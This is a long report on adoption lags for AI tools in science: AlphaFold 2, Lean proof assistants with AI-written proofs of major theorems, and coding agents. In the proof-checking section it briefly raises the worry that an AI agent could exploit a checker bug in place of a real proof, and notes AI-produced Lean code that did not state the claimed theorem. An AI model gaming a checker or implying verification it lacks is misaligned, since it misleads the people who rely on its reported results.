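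X-ray crystallography offers more direct evidence of use than citations, which may be only polite mentions. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and record the resulting pattern. The pattern lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the protein's shape, so they usually start from a similar structure and adjust it until it fits the data. Until 2021, this method, called molecular replacement, required a related protein whose structure had already been solved. Hill and Stein examined which starting structures crystallographers reported. By early 2024, over half of those working on proteins with no solved relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those working on proteins with one. These shares include only experiments that used molecular replacement and named a starting structure, but they suggest an adoption lag of under three years for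 this task.

For other tasks, adoption still lags. *What Was AlphaFold?*, by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, quotes a survey of structural biologists from a later version of Hill and Stein's paper. Only 6% said they trusted predictions enough to skip experiments always or most of the time, while 29% said they never did. They have reasons for caution. In a comparison of about 100 structures that Hill and Stein describe, AlphaFold 2 had clearly misplaced around 10% of the amino acids it was very confident about. It also usually predicts one default shape, but a biologist may want to know how the protein changes when a drug binds to it.

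### What it did to research

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures deposited from 2017 to early 2024 and found no decline after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021, which suggests that it did not replace experiments. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects. The predictions mostly helped with experiments. Among proteins with no detectable solved relative, the share of crystal structures solved by molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half.

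Hill and Stein also asked whether other biologists began to study different proteins. Before AlphaFold 2, only about 8% of the 570,000 or so proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure. A prediction added little for these proteins, so they served as a comparison group for the rest. The study compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers because the already-solved proteins started with at least nine times as many papers each. For example, if papers on solved proteins grew by 10% and papers on unsolved ones by 32%, the relative increase would be 20% (1.32 / 1.10 = 1.2). The study's estimates were between 16% and 25%, and the summary in NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) gives more than 35% for 2024 alone. The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold 2.

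Early drug research did not shift towards proteins with newly predicted structures, although the data are noisy and leave out most of what companies do in private. Hill and Stein think biologists first have to establish what these proteins do in a disease. If so, a tool can spread quickly in one field but have little effect on the next until slower work there is done.

Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold 2 made structural biology more adventurous. Sun and colleagues found that the share of projects on new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after the release and by late 2024 was 4.4 points above the old trend. Mohnen and Gans (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. For each of 530,495 proteins, they measured how much of the chain AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence, and compared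 deposits of structures before and after the release. High-confidence prediction of the full chain raised deposits by 41% and follow-up work on already-solved proteins by 64%. It did not raise the number of first structures, and the proteins that biologists did solve for the first time were more often close relatives of known proteins.

The 41% compares well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones. It is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total because work can move from one group to the other without changing the total. The disagreement over new proteins is harder to explain. Sun and colleagues found the change mainly among proteins with confident predictions, but Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures for those proteins. The studies define a new protein differently, and Sun and colleagues rely on an old trend that might have ended anyway.

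According to Hill and Stein, a 2026 study by Qian found that structural biologists moved away from very well-predicted proteins, especially those that few other researchers needed. But Hill and Stein themselves saw hardly any such move in the field as a whole. They also describe a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that academic prediction laboratories run by life scientists responded to the first AlphaFold, from 2018, by hiring more computer scientists.

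Google DeepMind highlights a more favorable finding by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. Some of that difference may come from which researchers chose to use the tool. According to Hill and Stein, a 2026 study by Yu found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold 2.

### Why AlphaFold 2 spread faster

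Cheaper computing explains little of the difference. Computing prices fell for decades while CASP scores hardly moved, and prices did not fall far between 2018 and 2020, when the best score rose from about 60 to about 90. After the release, biologists needed almost no computing of their own, because DeepMind had already run the predictions for everybody. Computing power mattered more for density functional theory, since a chemist in 1973 could barely treat a molecule of a dozen heavy atoms. But cheaper computers also helped the competing methods, so they cannot be the only reason chemists switched to density functional theory.

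The jump in accuracy is a much stronger explanation. The Protein Data Bank and CASP already existed when the first AlphaFold won in 2018, and DeepMind released the code, but biologists did not think it good enough to replace experiments. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi judged the 2018 result to be within the usual expectations of academic progress and the 2020 result to be very different. Comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of accuracy on adoption, because the free database of predictions was also new in 2021.

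The crystallographers' choices are a better test because all of them had the same free database. Those without a solved structure of a related protein to start from used AlphaFold predictions about five times as often as those with one, a gap that infrastructure can't explain. They probably did so because a prediction was much more useful when they had nothing else to start from. Hybrid seed similarly spread faster where farmers gained more from it. Use of density functional theory also grew quickly soon after its accuracy improved, without anything like the AlphaFold database.

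Prepared infrastructure probably shortened several steps of the adoption lag. The database gave researchers access to the predictions. CASP gave biologists an independent reason to trust them, so each laboratory didn't have to test them first. Crystallographers already had software that started from a known structure, and they could give it a predicted one instead. But the chemists' lag was only two to seven years once their functionals were good enough, compared with under three for the crystallographers. Judging from these two cases, preparation may have saved a few years, or none.

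The field's shared data and benchmarks probably saved far more time before AlphaFold 2's release than after it. Without the Protein Data Bank, DeepMind would have had almost nothing to train on, and without CASP, researchers would have found it harder to tell which ideas worked. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral, who joined the field in 2017, describes the decade before AlphaFold 2 as one of "slow, unglamorous progress toward a single idea".

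Preparation on that scale is expensive. At $100,000 each, the 170,000 structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from would cost $17 billion to produce. Biologists solved them over about fifty years, mostly to understand particular proteins, and journals made them share the results. Nobody funded this work to prepare for an AI system. Scientific American reported in 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold group, but biologists can still use the database.

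## Proof assistants in mathematics

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written as code. Proof assistants have existed since the 1970s, but for decades few mathematicians used them. AI systems later became able to write the code, and by November 2026 they had produced checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Both proofs rely on Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics that Lean's users began in 2017. Mathlib was already available for these systems to use, as the Protein Data Bank was for AlphaFold 2.

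### How a proof assistant works

A simple example is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, used it in a talk, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026). In Lean it could look like this:

```
def IsOdd (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ m, a = 2 * m + 1

theorem odd_square (a : Nat) (h : IsOdd a) : IsOdd (a * a) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h
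  use 2 * m * m + 2 * m
  rw [hm]
  ring
```

The top line defines an odd number as one that equals 2m + 1 for some whole number m. The theorem states that if a number a is odd (assumption h), then a × a is odd too. Everything after "by" is the proof. The "obtain" line extracts the number m from h. The "use" line gives 2m² + 2m as the number that shows a × a to be odd, which leaves a × a = 2(2m² + 2m) + 1 to be proved. The "rw" line replaces a with 2m + 1, and "ring" does the algebra. If the "use" line had given 2m² + m by mistake, "ring" would have failed and Lean would have rejected the proof.

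A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof. Anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof, but they still have to read the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, which is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the theorem as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

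### Why few mathematicians used one

Mathematicians leave out steps that their readers can fill in, but a proof assistant needs nearly all of them. The best-known measurement of the extra work comes from software, where the engineers who verified the seL4 operating system kernel spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and building the kernel (Langley, 2026, *We have proof automation now*). In mathematics, 28 people contributed to a formal proof of Carleson's theorem, a difficult result about adding up waves to rebuild a function, and wrote 35,000 to 40,000 lines of new code.

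Proof assistants were also unpleasant to learn. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* quotes the computer scientist Nick Benton, who wrote in 2006 that he had "rarely felt as stupid and frustrated" as in his first weeks with Coq (now called Rocq). Jarod Alper, a mathematician who took up Lean in about 2021, found it finicky and hard even to install. In *Embracing AI and Formalization* (Alper, 2025), he says he gave up on learning it alone and started a student group instead.

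Formalisation took much longer because libraries were missing. Before anyone can formalise a theorem about curved spaces, someone has to define a curved space in code and prove its basic properties. Formal proofs of the four colour theorem (2005) and the odd order theorem (2012) each took about as much code as Rocq's main mathematical library, which has 150,000 lines.

After all this work, a mathematician usually had a proof of something that colleagues already believed. Alex Kontorovich, who edited a journal's special issue on proof assistants, notes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that journals assess whether a result is correct and whether it is interesting, and Lean can only help with correctness. Spending a year on new theorems would probably have done more for most careers. As with hybrid corn on poor land, the gain was too small for most people to adopt proof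 assistants.

### Lean and Mathlib

De Moura began writing Lean in 2013, and Carnegie Mellon University taught the first course with it in 2015. Lean FRO, a nonprofit that has developed Lean since 2023, publishes a timeline of its growth. The table combines that timeline with figures from de Moura, *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) and *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026).

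| Date | Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Members of the online forum | over 5,000 | Lean FRO |
| September 2024 | Members of the online forum | over 10,000 | Lean FRO |
| May 2025 | University courses taught with Lean | over 50 | Lean FRO |
| 2025 | Lines of code in Mathlib | 1.9 million | Baanen and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Installations in the VS Code editor | over 100,000 | Lean FRO |
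| May 2026 | Installations in VS Code and similar editors | over 250,000 | de Moura |
| May 2026 | Theorems in Mathlib | over 270,000 | de Moura |
| August 2026 | Theorems in Mathlib | 285,000 | Rothgang |
| August 2026 | Contributors to Mathlib | 770 | Rothgang |

Moving the library to Lean 4 took a lot of work because Lean 4 was effectively a new language and could not run the old code. Volunteers translated about a million lines in ten months, working from a rough draft made by a program, and finished in the summer of 2023. They left more than 5,000 notes in the code about workarounds, and about 1,500 remained two years later.

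Lean drew wide attention through the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, challenged Lean's users to check one of his own difficult proofs. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with it and still had "some small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz verified the proof with only minor corrections and also simplified it. Lean FRO gives July 2021 as the completion date, but the Mathlib community announced completion in July 2022. According to Alper, the team reached its initial target within six months and finished the whole challenge within a year and a half, so the earlier date probably comes from news coverage of the initial target.

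The next famous project went much faster. In November 2023 Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians who had just proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, organised its formalisation. The conjecture is roughly that if adding the members of a set to one another produces few new numbers, the set must have a simple structure. Volunteers finished in three weeks, before the four had submitted their paper to a journal. The proof differed greatly from the Liquid Tensor Experiment's in length and in how much groundwork it needed, so the 25-fold difference in time doesn't measure how much faster Lean had become. But the project shows that by 2023 a well-organised group could formalise some new research quickly enough for a referee to benefit.

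### How many mathematicians that is

There is no reliable count of working mathematicians. If we assume 100,000 worldwide, purely for illustration, the 770 people who have ever contributed to Mathlib equal less than 1% of that number. Some contributors are students or programmers, so the share of mathematicians who have contributed is even smaller. But many people use Mathlib without contributing to it. There are more than twice as many installations as the assumed number of mathematicians, so many must be by students or programmers, or on second computers.

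Regular users were therefore probably a small minority before 2026, even though Lean had been able to check some research since 2021. Kontorovich compares Lean to LaTeX, the typesetting program that few people liked at first and almost all mathematicians now use, and expects Lean to become just as common in a few generations. This may happen much sooner, because AI has removed most of the labour of using Lean.

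### Why Lean, and not Rocq or Isabelle

Lean became the leading proof assistant in mathematics even though it did not have the most formalised mathematics. According to Baanen and colleagues, Lean's library, Mathlib, had 1.9 million lines, compared with 3.7 million for the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 4.8 million for Isabelle's archive, about half of which concerns algorithms. By 2025 Isabelle's users had formalised 92 theorems from a well-known list of 100, and Lean's users had formalised 79.

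Alper thinks Lean isn't fundamentally better than its rivals, but that it attracted more users at the start, partly because well-known mathematicians such as Buzzard promoted it, and then grew like a social network. This is plausible, since people want to use the program their colleagues can help them with.

Mathematicians also had technical reasons to choose Lean. Rocq and Lean can both describe the elaborate objects of modern geometry more naturally than Isabelle can, but Rocq's main mathematical library is small. Isabelle's archive is large but consists of separate contributions. Lean's Mathlib is a single library whose maintainers require all its parts to fit together, so a proof about geometry can use a result from algebra without translation. Lean was probably the only one of the three with both a language suited to modern geometry and a large, unified library.

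Funding also helped Lean. In 2021 the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon $20 million for a centre focused on Lean, and by 2026 Lean FRO had 20 engineers. AI companies then had good reason to choose the program that the most mathematicians were actively using, and their choice attracted still more people. Most published accounts of this history come from people who use, build or fund Lean, so they may understate the role of luck.

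### When AI could write Lean

In July 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed three days for the hardest problem it solved, far longer than the students get. In 2025 the start-up Harmonic reached gold with a Lean-based system called Aristotle, and ByteDance reached silver with Seed Prover.

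Proof assistants suit this kind of training unusually well. Alper compares it to the training of AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Proof steps are like moves, and the statements still to be proved are like board positions. The model tries a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and training makes the successful steps more likely. No mathematician has to check the attempts, so a company can run as many as its computers allow.

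Mathematicians themselves gained much less at first. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025, before coding agents became popular. Of the 27 who gave a usable answer about what they wanted, 19 wanted AI to automate core parts of formalisation, but 18 wanted to keep creative or strategic control. Unreliability was the main complaint, even among regular AI users.

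Collins and colleagues also asked seven people to formalise six problems each, three with any AI tools they liked and three without. The tools raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. They made no clear difference to time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower, so the experiment could easily have missed a large saving. Most participants did much of the work themselves and used AI to find existing theorems or complete a line. The one participant who left most of the work to AI had little experience of Lean or mathematics and solved only one problem.

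In *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Mitchell Taylor describes attending about ten hours of Lean classes in autumn 2025 and probably being the worst student there. In February 2026, a colleague suggested that language models might now be able to formalise their research, and within a month they had formalised two of their joint papers in Lean. By November, more than a dozen people in their field had done the same. One of them, who had never used Lean before March, went on to produce several million lines of code with AI.

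Taylor now uses Lean during research as well as at the end. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six parts that must all fit together, and checking each part as they finish it lets the authors take more risks with the next. These mathematicians adopted the tool for this task within a few months of it becoming usable. They are hardly typical, since one had worked at Microsoft Research and had expected the change since 2023.

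### The proofs of 2026

Buzzard has a five-year, £1 million grant to work on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In August 2026, agents based on Anthropic's Claude formalised a complete proof in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that Buzzard had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, while the AI proof also covers those results. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than £1 million. Anthropic says the agents produced about six billion tokens (word fragments) but does not give the cost.

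The agents depended on a platform called Prove2Me, built by researchers at Columbia University. It divides a theorem into smaller ones, records which depend on which, and lets many agents work on them at once. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) says that earlier attempts without the platform failed because the agents lost track of these dependencies and repeated one another's work. The model could presumably write most of the individual proofs before anyone could get it to prove the whole theorem.

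The Fermat project added almost nothing to what mathematicians knew about Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved by 1995. In September, however, OpenAI published a new solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say that the ordinary-language version is mostly incomprehensible, so the Lean proof is the main reason to believe the solution.

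On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proved the statement in Mathlib, and several independent checkers had accepted it. By comparison, referees found an error in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Wiles submitted in 1993, and Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, recalls that the corrected version took months of painstaking work to verify.

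Understanding the Riemann proof takes longer than checking it. The day after the proof's release, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide written with AI's help, and a 265-page version a day later. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) states that the longer guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, although the Lean code covers them.

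### More code than people can read

Mathlib has 28 maintainers, who make the final decision on each contribution, and 32 other reviewers. Many have full-time academic jobs. Even in 2025, about 1,500 proposed changes were open. If these 60 people split the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof evenly, each would have to read more than 200,000.

Mathlib's maintainers have good reasons to read AI-written code before accepting it. The kernel can confirm that a theorem is true, but a library also needs general definitions that other people can build on. Anthropic acknowledges in its technical report that the Fermat code isn't yet in a form Mathlib would accept. In early 2026 the company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof about the densest packing of spheres, a problem that a group of mathematicians was already formalising. Avigad and colleagues report that the group tried to clean up the AI's code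 for the eight-dimensional case, then threw it away because starting again was less trouble. The group used plenty of help from AI when it started again, so its objection was to the quality of the code.

Rothgang warns that even well-meant AI contributions could burn out reviewers when contributors don't understand what they submit. Mathlib requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and bans AI-written comments. Tau Ceti, a separate library started in July 2026, accepts code written and reviewed by AI, while people decide what the library should cover.

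Large AI-written proofs also need more careful checking. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard's blog reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it.

AI models have also become good at finding bugs in the checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026. Breitner worries that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, but had seen none do this without being told to. In response to the bugs, Breitner used Claude to write a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche in October, five weeks before mathematicians needed it for the Riemann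 hypothesis.

### What the library was worth

Mathematicians had built Mathlib years ahead, so it was ready when AI became able to use it. The Riemann hypothesis is a good example. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had formally stated the hypothesis in Mathlib and developed the theory of the functions it concerns, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes. Experts had examined and agreed on that statement long before the AI proof arrived, so confirming that the 17-million-line proof proved the right statement took a day.

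Two problems suggest how long a formal statement can become when Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. Mathlib lacked many of the necessary definitions, so an AI system wrote them, and anyone who wants to be sure that the theorem is stated correctly must read about 5,600 lines. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Stating the Hodge conjecture, which is still unproved, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib contains.

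Mathlib saved AI systems less of the work of proving. The Fermat code is more than five times the size of Mathlib and the Riemann code more than seven times, so the systems wrote far more mathematics than they found there. Some of that code may be repetition, since Rubinstein's page records a shortened Riemann proof five days after the original. Still, a library's proofs seem to become less valuable once AI can write new ones, while definitions and statements that experts have examined seem to keep their value.

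Mathlib's size can't fully explain why Lean gained so much from AI, because Isabelle and Mizar had more code and gained much less. An active community and shared definitions seem to have mattered at least as much. Prove2Me, con-leche and comparator (one of the programs that matched the Riemann proof to Mathlib's statement) also helped, though all three appeared or first proved useful only in 2026. People who had already spent years on Lean could build them quickly.

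### What AI companies gained

AI companies were among those that benefited most from this volunteer work. Google DeepMind, ByteDance, Harmonic, Axiom, Mistral and DeepSeek have all built systems that write Lean. These systems can learn from Mathlib's proofs and use its theorems, and Lean's kernel checks their work automatically. In AI safety, spillover is the benefit that capabilities research gets from safety research. Mathlib isn't strictly an example, because its contributors were doing mathematics, but the benefit arose in the same way. They published a tool that anyone could use, and capabilities researchers had the most computing power to use it.

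The companies also had capable tools earlier. AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for competition problems at medal level in July 2024, 19 months before Taylor found that an ordinary subscription was enough to formalise research papers. That gap somewhat overstates the companies' head start, because solving competition problems and formalising research papers are different tasks. Still, Alper complained in 2025 that companies published impressive results in journals such as *Nature* but rarely released anything working mathematicians could use.

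It's hard to say how much Lean contributed to AI's general ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so companies had another route to strong mathematical reasoning. Formal proofs may have helped more with long arguments, where one unnoticed mistake invalidates everything that follows. The companies have not published a comparison that would separate the effects of the two approaches.

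Some of the benefit has returned to Lean's developers and to mathematicians. In July 2026 Amazon's automated reasoning group made the largest donation in Lean FRO's history, and Harmonic has donated too. Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of open conjectures stated in Lean. Mathematicians who can pay for a leading model can now get months of formalisation done in days.

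## Coding assistants and coding agents

Most professional programmers adopted coding agents within about a year of the first popular ones going on sale, faster than crystallographers adopted AlphaFold 2. Scientists who write code could subscribe to the same agents on the same day, but in early 2026 far fewer of them seem to have used agents every week, so access alone can't explain the difference. Counting users is also easier than measuring how much time the tools save, and in a well-known 2025 experiment AI made experienced programmers slower.

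### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, was the first widely used AI coding assistant. It suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could write a whole program from a description, but users had to copy the program into a file, run it and paste any error messages back into the chat. Coding agents, which became popular in 2025, do all of this themselves.

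Suppose a climate scientist's program crashes on one month of temperature data. Autocomplete can finish the line she is typing, and a chatbot can suggest a cause if she describes the crash. An agent can open the data, find that that month's file uses commas as decimal points, change the program and rerun it until it works.

People still make most of the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took an average of about ten actions per instruction, such as reading a file or running a command.

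### How quickly programmers adopted them

The longest series of figures comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the results of the site's yearly surveys from 2023 to 2025, and *Agents on a leash* (2026) adds a smaller Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 people about agents. The other figures in the table are from JetBrains (2026), which makes programming software. More than 15,000 professional developers answered its latest survey.

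| Date | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Use AI tools for development | 44% | Stack Overflow |
| 2024 | Use AI tools for development | 62% | Stack Overflow |
| 2025 | Use AI tools for development | 79% | Stack Overflow |
| 2025 | Use AI agents at work, however rarely | 31% | Stack Overflow |
| January 2026 | Regularly use an AI tool at work | 90% | JetBrains |
| April 2026 | Use AI agents at work, however rarely | 59% | Stack Overflow |
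| May–July 2026 | Use coding agents at work at least weekly | 90% | JetBrains |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Only 50% of the people in Stack Overflow's April survey used agents at least weekly, and that share can't have risen to 90% within a few weeks. The April survey included students and executives, but even among full-stack developers, who build whole web applications, the figure was only 51%. The two companies probably reached different kinds of programmers, and respondents may disagree about what counts as an agent, since many code editors now have one built in. A cautious estimate is that at least half of professional programmers used agents every week by mid-2026.

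The changes over time are also uncertain. The share of respondents who used no AI rose from 14% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey to 21% in its April 2026 survey, which suggests that the two samples differ. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow's respondents are volunteers recruited mainly through its website, and that the question about AI use changed in 2026. Still, daily use of agents rose from 14% to 37% between the two surveys, and these problems can't easily explain such a large increase.

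Public code provides a check on self-reported AI use. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise AI-written functions (short blocks of code that each do one job). They applied it to more than 30 million commits (saved changes) by 160,097 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. According to the Complexity Science Hub, where several of them work, AI's share of new Python functions in the United States rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% in early 2025, when it was 12% in China. The network can make mistakes, and the study doesn't cover companies' private code.

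In 2025, 79% of developers used AI tools, but AI wrote less than a third of new Python functions, even in the United States. Many people had adopted the tools without yet relying on them heavily, as with the technologies that economists compare across countries. Counts of agents' work are more recent but less complete. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems' abilities and potential dangers, estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of all GitHub commits. Anthropic says the share of GitHub projects with any coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026.

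Programmers may have adopted these tools quickly because they can test much of the output within seconds. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said they trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it, while only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Programmers also tend to avoid using AI where a mistake would be serious. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to release, run or repair software that customers depend on.

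### How quickly scientists adopted them

Scientists who program often have little training in it, and many first used AI as a substitute for a manual. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 199 researchers at the University of Michigan who had used AI to write code. Most used a chatbot instead of an assistant inside their code editor. In interviews, researchers said they had to work in several programming languages they knew only superficially. They usually checked AI-written code by running it and looking at the result. They were confident they would catch mistakes, but records of their sessions showed several cases where AI had introduced unintended behaviour that could have affected the science.

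The most detailed figures on agents are from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists who work with quantitative data. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Among the AI users who used agents less often or not at all, 77% had used AI to write code. Including the regular agent users, about two-thirds of all respondents had used AI for programming, more than three times the share who regularly used agents.

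Use of agents varied much more between fields than AI use in general. It was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists, 6% among both public health and communication researchers, and 4% among education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used agents, but less than half that share of tenured professors did. Researchers with typically male names used them at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names, even within the same discipline and career stage. The gap was slightly larger among people who had already tried AI, so it wasn't simply due to fewer women having tried AI. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use agents than those elsewhere.

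Anthropic, which sells one of these agents, recruited the respondents for a study that offered free access to it. The offer probably attracted people who were already curious about AI, which would make 20% too high for social scientists as a whole. It might also have appealed less to people who already paid for an agent. However, the respondents resembled an earlier group that had received a more general invitation. The question covered only command-line agents, so the survey missed anyone who used agents only through a desktop app.

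A count based on public code gives a much lower figure. In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Yang (2026) started with about 14 million profiles on ORCID, which gives researchers permanent ID numbers, and narrowed them to 15,933 scientists with recent peer-reviewed papers and a linked, active GitHub account. Claude Code lists itself as a co-author of its commits by default, so Yang could search for its name. By February 2026, it had appeared in commits by 331 of these scientists, or 2.1%. By field, the share ranged from about 1.4% in mathematics and environmental science to 3.4% among economists and social scientists.

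Both methods put economists near the top, but their estimates of adoption differ about tenfold. Yang's count misses private code, other companies' agents and anyone who turns off the co-author line. It also includes people who used Claude Code only once, so it isn't strictly a count of adopters. Economists often keep a project's code private until they publish the paper, which would make them especially hard to count this way. The true share of scientists who had adopted agents by early 2026 was probably between the two figures.

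The two sources' results also differ for senior researchers. Yang found that use was lowest among scientists three to ten years after their first paper and higher among those earlier or later in their careers, and attributes the dip to caution before tenure. In Anthropic's survey, tenured professors used agents much less than doctoral students did. The senior scientists in Yang's sample have active GitHub accounts, so they may be unusually keen programmers, whereas many professors leave coding to their students.

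Yang projected that about 10% of these scientists would use Claude Code by the end of 2026. That would be a fivefold increase in ten months, and it is hard to predict from early adoption when growth will slow. There is some newer evidence of growth. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 28% of academic researchers used AI agents daily and another 9% weekly. But the respondents visit a website for programmers, so they probably use such tools more than most academics do.

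Weak programming skills don't seem to be much of an obstacle once people start using an agent. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was evidence, such as a passed test. In sessions that produced code, users in software occupations met this standard 34% of the time, and all of the ten largest occupational groups were within seven percentage points of them. Knowing the subject mattered more. Across all sessions, people whom Claude rated as novices at the task had a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. These figures exclude people who never used an agent, so they do little to explain why so many education researchers hadn't adopted one.

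Money and rules may matter for some of them. Yang says that universities still have trouble arranging suitable subscriptions for their staff. Yang also says that hackathons, where people spend a day or two building something together, are a good way to get scientists started. The suggestion about hackathons fits the earlier finding that scientists are more likely to adopt AI if they have colleagues who already use it.

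### Whether the tools save time

The social scientists who used agents reported more output than colleagues in the same field and at the same career stage. Over six months they had started about 10% more empirical projects and posted about 75% more working papers, but had not submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic cautions that the gap may exist because more productive people adopted agents first. It is also running an experiment that gives some researchers access to Claude Code.

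METR ran such an experiment with programmers between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks from their own to-do list, divided large ones into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which of the 246 tasks they could use AI for. On those tasks, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

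Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the developers used AI models from early 2025 on projects they already knew very well. It also provides little evidence about beginners or people working with unfamiliar code. But the developers were wrong about AI's effect even on their own work, which suggests that many programmers adopted it before it saved them any time. Agents may have become useful to experienced developers like these only in the second half of 2025, in which case their adoption lag would be well under a year.

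METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help, though the confidence intervals for both groups include no effect. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

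METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case METR told them to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and a sixth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI would cut the total from 30 hours to 12, a saving of 60%. If the developer keeps the sixth task out of the trial, METR will measure no saving.

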